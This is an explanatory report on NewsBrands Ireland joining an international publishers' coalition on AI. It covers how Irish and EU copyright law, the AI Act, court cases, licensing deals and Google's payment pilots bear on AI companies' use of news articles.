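# NewsBrands Ireland and the international publishers' coalition on AI and publisher rights

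## Who NewsBrands Ireland is and what the dispute with AI companies is about

NewsBrands Ireland, the trade body of Ireland's national news publishers, joined an international coalition on artificial intelligence (AI) and publisher rights in November 2026. AdWorld reported this on 27 November in *NewsBrands Ireland Joins International Coalition on AI and Publisher Rights* (2026). The headline does not name the coalition, but it is almost certainly SPUR (Standards for Publisher Usage Rights), a non-profit coalition of news publishers formed in 2026 that sets standards for AI use of journalism. This is an inference based on the fact that SPUR works on the same subject, recruits internationally and, according to its *Frequently asked questions*, accepts trade bodies as affiliate members.

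The dispute is about AI companies copying news articles to build their models and answer users' questions. Publishers complain that the companies mostly do this without permission or payment.

### What NewsBrands Ireland does

The organisation was formerly called National Newspapers of Ireland. According to The Irish Times' *Newspaper body rebrands to reflect digital activities*, it changed its name because demand for online news was growing and many members had come to give print and online equal weight. NewsBrands Ireland's *About Us* divides its work into public policy, advertising, and the promotion of journalism and news literacy. The organisation lobbies ministers and regulators on issues such as copyright and AI, encourages advertisers to buy space in newspapers, and runs the Irish Journalism Awards and a journalism programme for secondary schools. The page does not cover funding,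 but trade bodies are usually funded by their members' subscriptions, and NewsBrands Ireland presumably is too.

In April 2026 NewsBrands Ireland's *Our Members* listed 17 titles and websites. They belong to six companies:

| Company | Titles and sites on the list |
| --- | --- |
| Reach | Irish Daily Mirror, Irish Sunday Mirror, Irish Mirror.ie, Irish Daily Star, Buzz.ie |
| DMGT (Daily Mail and General Trust) | Irish Daily Mail, The Irish Mail on Sunday, Mail Online, Extra.ie, Evoke.ie |
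| News Corporation | The Irish Sun, The Irish Sun on Sunday, The Sunday Times |
| Irish Times Group | The Irish Times, Irish Examiner |
| Business Post | The Business Post |
| Irish Farmers Journal | Irish Farmers Journal |

Thirteen of the 17 titles belong to Reach, DMGT and News Corporation, which have their head offices in London or New York, so whoever decides whether to license them to an AI company probably does not work in Dublin. RTÉ's *AI could destroy democratic institutions in Ireland, committee hears* gives a figure of 16 "national news publishers", which evidently refers to titles rather than companies.

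NewsBrands Ireland's list of members does not include Mediahuis Ireland, the country's biggest newspaper group, which publishes the Irish Independent and the Belfast Telegraph. Media-ownership.eu, a research site on who owns Europe's media, puts Mediahuis Ireland's total sales and reach well ahead of those of the Irish Times Group. Its parent company, however, is a founding member of SPUR, and DMGT took a seat on SPUR's board in November 2026 (Owen, 2026, *Daily Mail joins the coalition of publishers taking on AI news scrapers*). If SPUR is the coalition in question, several Irish titles were already connected to it through their owners.

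Copyright in a news story normally belongs to the publisher that employs the reporter, or to the freelancer or agency that supplied the story, unless they have signed it over. NewsBrands Ireland does not own its members' journalism, so it cannot give an AI company permission to use The Irish Times' archive, set a price for the archive or oblige a member to accept an offer. It can lobby, run publicity and join other organisations in its own name.

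### Crawlers and the robots.txt file

In a hypothetical case, a reporter at an Irish daily spends a month examining a county council's accounts and finds that the council paid €4 million for forty modular homes, which have stood empty for a year. The paper publishes the story online at six on a Tuesday morning.

Soon afterwards, crawlers arrive. These programs fetch web pages automatically, for a search index, for AI training or to answer a user's question. A crawler requests the page from the newspaper's server much as a reader's browser does, and the server sends it. The server also logs the time, the page, the crawler's network address and whatever name the crawler sends. For example, OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, uses a crawler called GPTBot to collect text for training.

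Publishers give crawlers instructions in robots.txt, a small text file at a fixed address on the website. A publisher can ask a crawler to stay out with two lines, one giving the crawler's name and the other the part of the site it should avoid. A single slash stands for the whole site. These instructions are requests, and compliance is up to the crawler's operator. A compliant crawler fetches the file first and follows any rules listed under its name. Others skip the file or give a false name, and the newspaper's server still sends them the article because it does not enforce the file. Under RFC 9309, the internet standard for robots.txt, the rules are "not a form of access authorization".

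Publishers can put their stories behind a login or pay a security company to block known crawlers, but these barriers don't always work. In February 2026, a member of the AI committee of the Oireachtas (the Irish parliament) asked whether subscriptions would let publishers adapt. Sammi Bourke, who chairs NewsBrands Ireland, replied that "content behind paywalls is still being scraped", RTÉ reported. Her claim is technically plausible. Some paywalls send the whole article to the browser and only hide it, so a program that reads the underlying page gets the full text. Copies of a story also often appear on other sites without a paywall.

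Offering AI companies paid access does not guarantee that they will pay, either. According to CJR's *AI Agents Are Coming for News. Can Publishers Reclaim Control?*, Wikipedia had a paid data service for years while AI companies scraped its pages without paying, and it began to secure licensing agreements only after it complained publicly.

### Three uses of one story

An AI company, or a firm that supplies it with data, may keep a copy of the story to train a model, which means adjusting the model's internal parameters using a large body of text. Software breaks the text into fragments of words, and the model predicts each fragment from the ones before it. After each batch of predictions, the software adjusts the parameters slightly to make the correct fragments more likely. Once training ends, the model no longer uses the text itself. The modular homes story is one of a vast number of documents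 and has a very small effect on the finished model.

A publisher can see, at most, a crawler's visit in its log. It cannot tell from the log whether the story was used for training, and if the AI company got the text from someone else's copy, the log won't record a visit. Deirdre Veldon of the Irish Times Group, vice-chair of NewsBrands Ireland, raised this at the same committee hearing. She said publishers get acknowledgment from search engines, but with AI "we don't even get [...] acknowledgment that the content is being used" (The Irish Times, *EU laws ‘clearly inadequate’ to protect creators’ IP, Oireachtas committee hears*, 2026).

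When an AI company trains a model on a publisher's article, the publisher loses control of the copy, which it cannot remove from the finished model, and any fee it might have charged. Training does not immediately reduce its readership. Since nobody can say how much a single article contributed to the model, the natural form of payment is a lump sum or a yearly fee for a whole archive.

**Retrieval and grounding.** On Wednesday somebody asks a chatbot why the council's modular homes are empty. The model finished training months ago, and its parameters contain nothing on the subject. In the retrieval step, the system runs a search and fetches the newspaper's page, or has an outside service fetch it. In the grounding step, it adds passages from the story to the model's input for use in writing the answer. The user gets four sentences and perhaps a link.

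If the system fetched the page from the newspaper's own site, the log records the fetch. If the user clicks the link, it records that visit too. But the publisher does not know what the user asked, whether the answer included the story, or whether it got the €4 million right. CJR also says that when readers get news through AI tools, publishers have little control over the summary and cannot see who is reading it.

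Here the publisher stands to lose the reader's visit, along with some advertising money and the chance to sell a subscription. Losing potential subscribers is the bigger worry for some Irish titles. The Irish Times Group has around 150,000 print and digital subscribers, and Mediahuis Ireland has over 100,000 and wants 200,000, according to the Reuters Institute, a journalism research centre at Oxford University. However, publishers could charge per use, because a computer can count each retrieval and each grounded answer, although the computers that could do this belong to the AI companies and their suppliers.

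**Summaries above search results.** When somebody else types the same question into Google, a feature called AI Overviews shows an AI-written paragraph above the links, based on the modular homes story and two others. This is technically grounding too, but the publisher's bargaining position is much weaker because the story reached the summary through the search engine. A publisher that blocks Google's search crawler risks disappearing from the ordinary links as well. Tobitt (2026) reported in *Google promises ‘more focused deals’ with news publishers* that Sulina Connal, who leads Google's news partnerships in Europe, told publishers in February 2026 that an opt-out from AI Overviews that didn't affect search was a "huge engineering project".

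A newspaper can count the visitors who click through, but not the people who read only the summary. Bourke told the Oireachtas committee that more than three quarters of people who use AI search do not click through to the source, and that the traffic that used to follow a Google search was now lost. The first claim does not fully support the second, because many searches ended without a click before AI summaries existed. The loss is the difference between the old rate and the new one, which cannot be calculated from her figure alone.

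Payment for this use is the least certain of the three. Google does not accept that AI Overviews use journalism in a way that requires compensation, according to the media and marketing trade publication Digiday. But it has begun to pay some news publishers in an AI pilot. It announced the first payments in December 2025, and the Financial Times had joined the pilot by February 2026.

### Licences, collective licensing and standards

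A licence is permission to do something with a work that copyright would otherwise forbid, on stated terms and usually for money. In the simplest kind, a publisher makes its own deal. The daily that broke the modular homes story, for example, might agree with one AI company what the company may do with its archive, for how long, and what it will pay the daily. A publisher with a famous name and a large archive can do well this way, but a farming weekly may struggle to get a meeting with an AI company.

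In collective licensing, many copyright owners authorise one organisation to grant permission to use their work. The organisation sets a tariff, collects the fees and shares them among the owners. Newspaper Licensing Ireland does this for businesses that copy press cuttings. Collective licensing appeals to small publishers because a user deals with all the owners at once and cannot leave the small ones out.

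A technical standard is an agreed way of recording or stating something, and it does not grant permission or set a price. SPUR's standard is a common format in which AI companies would report what they do with publishers' content (Tobitt, 2026, *SPUR publishes 'common language' for tracking AI use of publisher content*). Really Simple Licensing (RSL) is also a standard, despite its name. It gives websites a machine-readable way to state the terms on which AI systems may use their content, but those terms are only an offer until an AI company accepts them.

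SPUR offers a standard but does not license content. It describes itself as "not a collective licensing organisation" and says its members keep "full autonomy over their own commercial relationships". NewsBrands Ireland's membership does not in itself bring Irish publishers any payment or give AI companies permission to use any content.

Affiliate membership probably does not make the individual publishers members of SPUR. When another trade body, the European Alliance of News Agencies (EANA), became an affiliate in August 2026, its 33 agencies gained a discount on SPUR membership, according to EANA's *European Alliance of News Agencies Joins the SPUR Coalition as Affiliate Member* (2026). A discount only makes sense if each agency still has to join separately. SPUR membership brings shared resources, a part in developing the standards, and joint advocacy. NewsBrands Ireland's terms may differ,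 but EANA's are the closest guide.

### What each side argues

Irish publishers argue that they pay for reporting and AI companies build products from it for free. "Gen AI is powered by journalism it refuses to pay for," Bourke told the Oireachtas committee, in remarks NewsBrands Ireland published the same day. Ruadhán Mac Cormaic, editor of The Irish Times, said at a conference in October 2026 that large language models had "hoovered up areas of the internet and didn't ask for any permission", according to The Irish Times' *Europe at ‘critical moment’ to regulate AI* (2026). The publishers want payment, and they want the law to make technology companies disclose exactly what content they use and how. By July 2026 they were also asking for talks between AI providers and rights holders on lasting licensing arrangements, as the Irish Examiner's *Newsbrands calls for Government policy to safeguard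 journalism* reported. They do not want AI stopped, and NewsBrands Ireland's *Artificial Intelligence* notes that its members have used such systems for years.

Google has set out the opposing view most plainly. Roxanne Carter, a senior public policy manager at the company, told a committee of the British House of Lords in January 2026 that Google should not have to pay to train AI on content that is freely available online. She argued that its AI products aim to create "wholly new content" rather than replicate publishers' work, and that publishers can opt out of training without suffering for it in search. *Google IP boss* (Tobitt, 2026) reports that she declined to say whether they can opt out of AI Overviews. Digiday concluded from the same testimony that Google will pay for access to content but not for training. Other AI companies, including OpenAI, have signed licences with some publishers.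 Danielle Coffey, who heads the American trade body News/Media Alliance, told Digiday that Google's willingness to pay was "mostly immaterial". She has a point wherever copyright law requires permission, because a company can't defend itself there with its own view of what deserves payment.

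## 2019 to 2026: the rights Irish publishers hold under copyright law

Irish news publishers hold two kinds of right over a story. Copyright protects the wording of an article and, in Ireland, lasts for 70 years after the author's death. The press publishers' right, which comes from Article 15 of the European Union's *Directive (EU) 2019/790* (2019), is newer, lasts for a much shorter time and covers only online uses by internet services. The same directive contains an exception for automated analysis of text, which AI companies rely on when they train models without a licence.

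In December 2026, publishers had a reasonable claim against a chatbot that repeated their wording, a weak claim against the training of AI models on their work, and no claim over the facts they reported. The EU's highest court had not yet ruled on any of these questions.

### The press publishers' right

Article 15 lets a publisher authorise or forbid others to copy its publication or make it available to the public. The right applies against "information society service providers", which in practice means commercial internet services such as search engines, news aggregators and chatbots. Legislators created it because publishers had trouble enforcing copyright online. A newspaper's website mixes staff reports with agency copy and freelance columns, so a publisher that sued over all of it had to show who had signed over which rights. Under Article 15, it only has to show that it published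 the material.

The right does not cover links, individual words or "very short extracts", a term the directive does not define. A search engine can therefore show a link with a few words of text without the publisher's permission. The right also does not apply to readers who share an article privately. Journalists and other authors are entitled to an appropriate share of what the publisher earns from the right.

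Protection lasts two years, counted from the 1 January after publication. If the modular homes story appeared in March 2026, the right in it would run to the end of 2028. By December 2026 the right had lapsed for everything published before 2024. Only copyright protects this older material, which is a large part of what a newspaper publisher can sell for AI training.

The publisher must also be established in an EU country. Britain left the EU without adopting the directive and has no equivalent right. An Irish publisher with a London owner can still qualify, but titles published by London companies, such as Mail Online, probably have to rely on copyright.

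### Text and data mining, and how to opt out

The directive defines text and data mining as "any automated analytical technique aimed at analysing text and data in digital form". Two articles permit copying for this purpose. Article 3 covers research organisations and cultural heritage institutions, such as universities and libraries, when they do scientific research. Publishers cannot opt out of this exception. Article 4 covers everyone else, including companies working for profit, provided the copier has lawful access to the work and the rightsholder has not reserved its rights.

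Under Article 4, a newspaper that does nothing has allowed the mining of every article on its open website. To prevent this, it has to reserve its rights "in an appropriate manner, such as machine-readable means". The directive's recitals (its introductory explanatory paragraphs) mention metadata and a website's terms and conditions but don't specify a format.

Most publishers reserve their rights with robots.txt, which was designed for another purpose. To block AI companies with it, a publisher needs to know the name of each of their crawlers. In *DPG Media v HowardsHome* (2024), the Amsterdam district court found that a group of Dutch publishers had not reserved their rights against a news-monitoring service, because their files excluded only a few named AI crawlers and did not name the service. The file also covers only the publisher's own site, so if another website copies the modular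 homes story, a crawler can collect it there without reading the newspaper's instructions.

The International Press Telecommunications Council (IPTC), which sets technical standards for news media, publishes guidance on opting out. Version 2.0 suggests crawler names to list in robots.txt and adds two protocols from late 2025, RSL and Content Signals. Content Signals lets a website state separately whether its pages may be used for search, for training or as input to an AI answer. Robots.txt cannot make these distinctions for a crawler used for several purposes. The IPTC regards both protocols as stopgaps. It would prefer an open standard from the Internet Engineering Task Force, which develops the internet's technical standards, but the task force's working group has struggled to agree on one.

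Creative Commons, the organisation behind the best-known free licences, also finds the system unsatisfactory. In its submission *Key Issues* (2026), it complains that there is no agreed standard and that crawlers do not respect the existing tools, and it proposes an EU register of opt-outs. News Media Europe, a trade body for publishers, wants to reverse the rule for the press so that mining would require a publisher's prior consent. That would help small publishers most, since they are the least likely to have staff who track crawler names.

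### The Irish regulations of 2021 and the missing negotiation mechanism

EU countries had until 7 June 2021 to write the directive into national law. Ireland did so that November, in the European Union (Copyright and Related Rights in the Digital Single Market) Regulations 2021. An Irish publisher would sue under these regulations, but Irish courts must interpret them in line with the directive, and the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) has final authority on what the directive means.

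While the government was preparing the regulations, NewsBrands Ireland asked for more than the right itself. Its entry in the public lobbying register describes a virtual meeting that covered the need for a mechanism to support publishers in negotiations with platforms "or compel the platforms to negotiate fairly". The concern was sensible, because the right to refuse is worth little to a newspaper that the platform can easily do without. The regulations follow the directive closely and contain no such mechanism.

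Italy and Belgium did create one, and technology companies challenged both. In Italy, if a publisher and a platform cannot agree, the communications regulator AGCOM sets "fair compensation". Meta took the matter to court, and the CJEU ruled on 12 May 2026. Rosati (2026), in *Italian transposition of press publishers’ right may be compatible with EU law*, explains that the CJEU accepted the Italian model on two conditions. A country may not replace publishers' power to forbid a use with a mere right to compensation, and a platform owes nothing if it does not use press publications or intend to. The Italian court has to decide whether Italy's law can be read to meet these conditions.

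The Belgian case is still pending. An Advocate General is an independent adviser who proposes a solution before the judges deliberate. In this case, Advocate General Maciej Szpunar considers that a country may set up a negotiation procedure supervised by a public authority, according to the CJEU's press release of 19 November, *Advocate General Szpunar examines the compatibility with EU law of Belgian legislation* (2026). In his view, the country may also require platforms to share the information needed to calculate a payment, if publishers keep it confidential, but both sides must remain free to walk away without a contract.

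Ireland could therefore probably still add what NewsBrands Ireland asked for. It could require a platform to negotiate and to disclose how it uses articles, which is the kind of information SPUR wants AI companies to report voluntarily. If Szpunar is right, however, Ireland could not force the platform to sign an agreement.

### What the AI Act adds

The EU's AI Act of 2024 requires companies that supply general-purpose AI models, the kind behind chatbots, to have a policy for complying with EU copyright law. The policy must include finding and respecting the reservations that publishers make under Article 4 of the 2019 Copyright Directive. The companies must also publish a "sufficiently detailed" summary of the content they used for training.

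Both duties have applied to new models since 2 August 2025. Models already on the market before that date have until 2 August 2027 to comply. The European Commission enforces the duties through its AI Office, so an Irish publisher has to take a complaint there rather than to a regulator in Dublin. Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to fine companies up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

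The summary is much less detailed than publishers would like. The Commission's template asks large companies to list the top 10% of the internet domains they scraped, ranked by the amount of content taken. The Irish Times might find its website on the list, but it would not learn which articles the company copied. A company could have copied a small site's entire archive without having to list the site. The summary also doesn't cover articles that a chatbot fetches to answer a question, unless the company also trains on them.

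Neither duty entitles publishers to payment. A summary might, however, give a publisher its first evidence for a copyright claim, because publishers currently have to prove copying that took place on someone else's computers. News Media Europe wants the law to presume that AI models use copyrighted works, so that the developer would have to prove it had not infringed. The Danish government has endorsed the idea.

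### Training: mostly permitted unless the publisher opted out

The CJEU's first case on generative AI arose from an article published by Like Company, a Hungarian firm that runs a free, advertising-funded news site about Lake Balaton. In July 2023 the site reported that a singer called Kozsó wanted to bring freshwater dolphins to an aquarium at the lake. According to *Google's Gemini can infringe press rights in 2 ways* (Rijo, 2026), a user asked Google's chatbot Gemini to summarise the article, and the response described a special pool, 25 metres long and 5 metres deep, and the objections of critics, none of which was in the article.

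Like Company sued Google in Budapest under the press publishers' right, without claiming copyright in the articles. It complained about both training and Gemini's answers. The Budapest court sent four questions in April 2025 to the CJEU, which held a hearing in March 2026. Szpunar, who is also the adviser in this case, delivered his opinion on 3 November, and the judges are now deliberating. His opinion does not bind them, but the court often follows such opinions (Cornelißen, 2026, *EuGH-Gutachten*).

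Szpunar advises the court not to answer the two questions about training. According to the CJEU's *Conclusiones del Abogado General ante el Tribunal de Justicia* (2026), he found no evidence that Google had trained Gemini on Like Company's articles. He also thinks training is not an "online use" of a publication. If he is right, the press publishers' right does not apply to training, and publishers have to rely on copyright instead.

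In *Opinion of Advocate General Szpunar* (2026), Szpunar nevertheless takes the view that the text and data mining exception generally permits training, subject to the conditions of Article 4. For example, a company may not train on copies from pirate sites, and publishers can opt out. He warns that some of his views on such hypothetical matters are provisional. But if the judges agree with him, an Irish newspaper that never reserved its rights will have little ground for complaint in the EU. One that did reserve them can object to copies made afterwards, if it can prove they were made.

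The Munich regional court ruled on 11 November 2025 that the exception does not cover song lyrics memorised by an AI model. In *GEMA v OpenAI*, the music rights society GEMA had sued over the lyrics of nine well-known German songs, which ChatGPT reproduced in response to simple requests. The court ruled largely in GEMA's favour. It reasoned that the memorised lyrics amounted to a copy inside the model, and that storing a text is not analysing it. It also held OpenAI, rather than the user, responsible for the output. The judgment was open to appeal when issued, and it does not bind Irish courts.

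Publishers should be careful about drawing broad conclusions from the Munich ruling. Models tend to memorise texts that appear many times in their training data, as popular lyrics do. A local story about modular homes probably appears only a few times, and a publisher that could not get the chatbot to repeat it would lack comparable evidence.

Another difficulty is that copyright is national, and many of the best-known models were trained in the United States, where publishers have brought separate lawsuits. Under the AI Act's recitals, any company that sells a model in the EU should respect European opt-outs, wherever it trained the model. But recitals are not operative rules, and a breach of the Act would not by itself make copying in California an infringement of Irish copyright.

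### Answers based on live articles: wording is protected, facts are not

Publishers have a stronger case on retrieval and grounding. When a chatbot fetches an article and uses it to write an answer, Szpunar considers this an online use of a press publication, so the press publishers' right can apply. He sees two ways the chatbot's provider can infringe that right.

One is unlawful access. The temporary copies a system makes of an article while preparing an answer can infringe if it got the article by circumventing an effective technical barrier, such as a paywall. This matters to the Irish titles that depend on subscriptions, and it bears on Bourke's complaint that AI companies scrape content behind paywalls. But a paywall that merely hides the text may not count as "effective", and neither may robots.txt, which only asks crawlers to stay away.

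A chatbot's answer also infringes if it recognisably reuses the article's form of expression, to the point where the reader no longer needs the original. Paraphrasing does not automatically avoid infringement. But an answer that only relates the facts does not infringe, because the right protects a publisher's investment in its publication without giving it a monopoly on the news.

If a chatbot tells a user what the council paid for the modular homes and how long they have been empty, the newspaper has no claim under Szpunar's test, even if the user learns everything she wanted to know and never visits the site. The newspaper may have a claim if the answer closely follows the reporter's descriptions and phrasing. This is hard on investigative journalism, because finding the facts is the expensive part and they get less protection than a columnist's prose.

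The test does not seem to help Like Company either. Szpunar thinks the company's example probably does not infringe. The pool mentioned in Gemini's response is unlikely to have helped the company's case, since Gemini invented it rather than taking it from the article. The Budapest court will decide whether the example infringes once the CJEU has ruled.

Szpunar would hold the provider responsible if such uses are inherent in its business model, or if it has not taken credible and effective measures against them. He also rejects Google's argument that publishers who leave their articles open to everyone have implicitly agreed to let chatbots use them. This may be the most useful part of the opinion for publishers, because most news sites leave at least some articles open.

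In their *Comment of the European Copyright Society on the request for preliminary ruling* (2026), Mezei, Kretschmer and colleagues call Like Company's complaint plausible but the Hungarian court's reference to the CJEU "problematic", and urge the judges to be cautious. Szpunar's advice to leave the training questions unanswered partly meets that call for caution.

### Summaries above search results

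Google's AI Overviews also draw on articles that Google has retrieved, so Szpunar's reasoning about chatbots should largely apply to them. Like Company included Overviews in its argument at the hearing, according to Digital Policy Alert, a database of technology regulation. But Szpunar's opinion is about Gemini, and Google could argue that a short summary with links is closer to an ordinary search result. An Overview that takes a fact from each of three articles may not reuse the expression of any of them.

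Even a publisher with a good legal claim may not be able to use it to negotiate. Szpunar believes that his approach leaves publishers in "a strong bargaining position", because chatbots need their articles to answer questions about the news. The competition scholar Thibault Schrepel disputes this. In *The first AI opinion and the bargaining position it assumes* (2026), he points out that Szpunar himself acknowledges that Google uses the same bots for search and for its chatbot, and that blocking them may affect how a site appears in search. Google can also base its answer on another newspaper's story.

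Schrepel's argument is stronger, at least for Google. OpenAI cannot remove an Irish newspaper from Google's results, so the newspaper loses less by refusing OpenAI than by refusing Google. But most stories have several sources, and any AI company can do without most publishers. The problem may be one for competition law rather than copyright. In December 2025 the Commission opened an investigation into Google's conduct, and Schrepel criticises Szpunar for not mentioning it.

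### The EU's copyright review

On 10 March 2026, the European Parliament called for new rules to protect creative works from AI training, as reported in Euronews' *EU Parliament votes for ‘permanent’ fix for AI copyright* (2026). Such resolutions do not change the law, because only the Commission can propose EU legislation. The Commission ran a consultation on copyright from 29 September to 3 November. It covered AI, online piracy, payments to music performers and scientific research, according to The Brussels Times' *EU probes copyright dilemmas from AI to live-event piracy in new consultation* (2026).

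National governments have since added pressure. Germany and ten other countries asked for legislation on 17 November (Euronews, *Germany and 10 other EU countries urge new copyright rules*, 2026). Three days later the group had grown to fifteen, including France, Poland and Spain (Hesse, *KI und Urheberrecht*, 2026). On 3 December thirteen countries, again led by Germany, called for a revision that would oblige AI companies to pay creators (Satellifacts, *UE / Droit d'auteur*, 2026). Ireland holds the presidency of the Council of the EU until the end of the year, so it chairs the ministers' meetings and by custom does not push its own position.

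The main argument for a right to payment is that licensing will never reach most rightsholders. *Sharing the Value of AI training* (2026), a paper from the European think tank Open Future, observes that licensing deals happen between the largest AI developers and the largest rightsholders. It proposes a collective payment tied to model training, so that AI companies would not have to negotiate with millions of owners and a small newspaper would receive something without having to interest an AI company in a deal. The idea has some support within the AI industry, where the French company Mistral called for a European content levy earlier in 2026.

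The chief objection is that publishers might have to give up their veto in return. Rosati argues that after the Italian ruling, proposals to let AI companies train without consent in exchange for payment have no legal foundation. This probably goes too far, because the court was telling member states how to apply the existing directive, which the EU's legislators can amend within the limits of the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights and international copyright treaties. Her concern about consent is still serious for a newspaper that wants to keep its archive out of a model or thinks it could get a better price by itself.

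Others doubt that the money would go to the right people. *AI licensing fees may bypass creators, University of Amsterdam paper argues* (Rijo, 2026) describes a paper warning that licence fees for AI training go to rightsholders, who are not necessarily the authors. In news, the rightsholder would often be the publisher rather than the reporter. Creative Commons opposes a new right to payment and prefers a levy that would pay into a general fund for open information. Irish publishers could receive very little from such a fund.

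Among the titles NewsBrands Ireland represents, well-known ones with valuable archives may do better with a stronger opt-out and their own deals, while small ones would probably gain more from collective payment. The Commission wants to improve creators' pay and also make it easier for AI companies to obtain copyrighted content, but one law seems unlikely to do much of both.

None of this will bring publishers money soon. The Commission proposed the current directive in September 2016, the EU adopted it in April 2019, and Ireland put it into law through regulations in November 2021. At the same pace, a right to payment proposed in early 2027 would reach Irish law in 2032.

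## 2023 to 2026: separate licences, lawsuits and falling search traffic

While courts and legislators worked on these questions, publishers dealt with AI companies one at a time. Some sold licences, some sued, and a few did both. *New York Times among surge of sign-ups to publisher AI coalition SPUR* (Tobitt, 2026) reports that by October 2026 OpenAI had signed around 20 licences with publishers and faced a similar number of lawsuits.

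Most of the money went to large publishers in large countries. The Irish Times (2026) reported in June that no Irish news publisher was part of any AI licensing deal. None appears to have sued an AI company either.

### What the licences cover and how they pay

The Associated Press and the German publisher Axel Springer were among the first news organisations to license their work to OpenAI, in 2023. By September 2026 Rob Kelly had recorded 99 AI licensing deals, according to The Media Copilot's *What 99 AI licensing deals reveal about the future of publishing* (2026). Kelly also found that training was becoming less common in the deals. One likely reason is that an AI company needs an archive only once for training and may already have copied it, whereas a chatbot that answers questions about the news needs new articles every day.

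Many licences let a chatbot show summaries and short quotations from a publisher's articles, with credit and a link. The Washington Post's 2025 agreement with OpenAI works this way. Le Monde's agreement with the AI search company Perplexity covers answers but excludes training. Some publishers get software as well as money. The Guardian, for instance, may use OpenAI's technology to build its own products, according to the running list of deals and lawsuits kept by Press Gazette, a British trade publication. The same list gives these terms:

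| Agreement | What the AI company may do | Payment |
| --- | --- | --- |
| News Corp and Meta, March 2026 | Use the archives of American and British titles and retrieve new articles | Up to $50 million a year for at least three years |
| Reach and Amazon, March 2026 | Use articles for the Nova model and for answers from the Alexa assistant | According to use |
| People Inc and Microsoft, November 2025 | Use articles in the Copilot assistant, bought through a marketplace | According to use |
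| More than 500 publications and ProRata, by June 2025 | Answer questions in ProRata's search engine | Half the revenue from the answers, shared among the publishers used |

A fixed fee gives the publisher a predictable income, but the AI company can use the articles as often as it likes. A publisher paid by use earns more when its work is popular but may earn almost nothing when it isn't, and it has to trust the AI company's count of uses. A contract can combine the two by guaranteeing a minimum and adding payments for use. The words "up to" in News Corp's agreement suggest that part of its fee is conditional.

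The prices paid to smaller publishers are mostly secret. In 2024 OpenAI was reportedly offering news organisations between $1 million and $5 million a year, while News Corp's agreement with OpenAI was reportedly worth more than $250 million over five years. Future, a British magazine publisher, described its OpenAI deal as "not financially material".

Three owners of NewsBrands Ireland titles have licences: News Corp with OpenAI and Meta, Reach with Amazon, and DMGT's publishing arm with ProRata. It is unclear whether these cover the Irish titles. The Irish Times' statement holds for publishers based in Ireland, but Reach may already be earning a little money from Amazon for articles in the Irish Mirror.

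### The New York Times and Amazon

The New York Times announced its agreement with Amazon in May 2025, a year and a half after it sued OpenAI. The agreement was still the newspaper's only AI licence in October 2026. It lets Amazon show summaries and short excerpts in products such as Alexa and train its own models on the content. It covers the newspaper, its recipe service NYT Cooking and its sports site The Athletic.

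Amazon pays the New York Times Company between $20 million and $25 million a year, the Wall Street Journal reported. That is close to 1% of the company's 2024 revenue of about $2.6 billion, and would not make up for a serious loss of subscribers. The fee covers both training and display, so outsiders cannot tell from it what Amazon thinks a single article is worth.

At the same proportion of revenue, a publisher with a turnover of €20 million would receive about €200,000 a year. Even this is probably optimistic, because Amazon was buying the work of one of the world's best-known newspapers, which had already shown it was willing to sue.

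### Google's trial payments

Google has avoided the large lump-sum licences that OpenAI signed, and pays publishers through several smaller programmes. The AI pilot it announced in December 2025 had grown to more than 200 publications by mid-2026, according to Erickson in *Google's ongoing commitment to supporting the information ecosystem*. Google pays these publishers for extra display rights and for delivering content in particular formats. It also pays more than 5,500 European publications for previews of their articles in search, including in its AI features. Some Irish titles are probably among them, so a publisher without an AI licence may still get some money from Google.

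A separate trial, the "AI contribution pilot", pays publishers for grounding. Davies and Guaglione (2026) report in *Google rolls out pay-per-value AI licensing program to publishers* that participating publishers see a monthly sum in Search Console, Google's dashboard for website owners. Google pays when it judges that a publisher's content contributed "significantly" to an answer from Gemini, AI Overviews or AI Mode, a chatbot-like version of search. Google does not explain how it calculates the sum.

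Suppose the pilot paid the newspaper €40 for the modular homes story. The newspaper could not tell whether Google had used the story in a thousand answers and paid four cents for each, or had counted only forty of those answers and paid a euro for each, so it would have no basis for asking for more.

About 100 publishers take part, according to The Information's *Google Is Paying About 100 Digital Publishers for AI Overviews*. One received over $1 million in a year and another about $50,000 to $60,000, according to Slashdot's *Google Reportedly Tests Paying Publishers For AI Search Results* (2026), which summarises the same reporting. Abu-Fadel's *Google tests AI payments to publishers, but payouts vary widely* (2026) reports that participants find the payments uneven and hard to predict. The difference may reflect how useful each site is to Google, but the publishers can't check this.

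Critics told Davies and Guaglione that the programme looks more like legal cover than a serious source of income. But it appeals more to small and medium-sized publishers than to large ones, so it may be one of the few offers a small Irish title could realistically expect.

### The American lawsuits

The New York Times sued OpenAI and its investor Microsoft in December 2023, accusing them of copying millions of its articles without permission to build competing products. Judge Sidney Stein of the federal court in Manhattan is hearing the case together with similar ones. In March 2025 he let the main claims proceed (OPB, *Judge allows New York Times copyright case against OpenAI to go forward*, 2025). In the opinion that followed in April, he found it plausible that users of the companies' products had also infringed copyright, but dismissed some of the publishers' other claims. In August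 2026 he refused to let the newspapers argue that Microsoft was more deeply involved in training (Whitford, *US judge spares Microsoft expanded AI infringement claims by newspapers*, 2026). None of these rulings settles whether OpenAI broke the law.

That depends mainly on fair use, an American doctrine that permits some copying without the owner's consent. Courts weigh four factors, and the two sides disagree most about whether the use is "transformative", meaning it gives the copied work a new purpose, and whether it harms the market for the original. Unlike the EU's text and data mining exception, fair use has no formal opt-out, so a publisher cannot defeat it simply by reserving its rights.

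On 4 September 2026 OpenAI, Microsoft and a group of five news organisations each asked Stein for summary judgment, a ruling without a trial on points where the facts are not in real dispute. OpenAI relies on two decisions by federal courts in California, *Kadrey v. Meta* and *Bartz v. Anthropic*, which found that training AI models on copyrighted works was fair use. The Times replies that the plaintiffs in those cases had not shown that the AI's output competed with their work, and that ChatGPT is a substitute for its journalism. Axios, which has a licence with OpenAI, sets out both positions in *Historic NYT v. OpenAI copyright battle heats up* (2026).

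OpenAI found 24 verbatim reproductions in 20 million chat logs, or about one in 830,000, while the publishers counted 10.8 million articles that the companies copied, according to PPC Land's *OpenAI and Microsoft ask judge to end 10.8 million article copyright case* (2026). Both figures can be right, because copying an article is different from reproducing it word for word in a chat. OpenAI's count also leaves out summaries and close paraphrases, which can replace a visit to the newspaper just as well.

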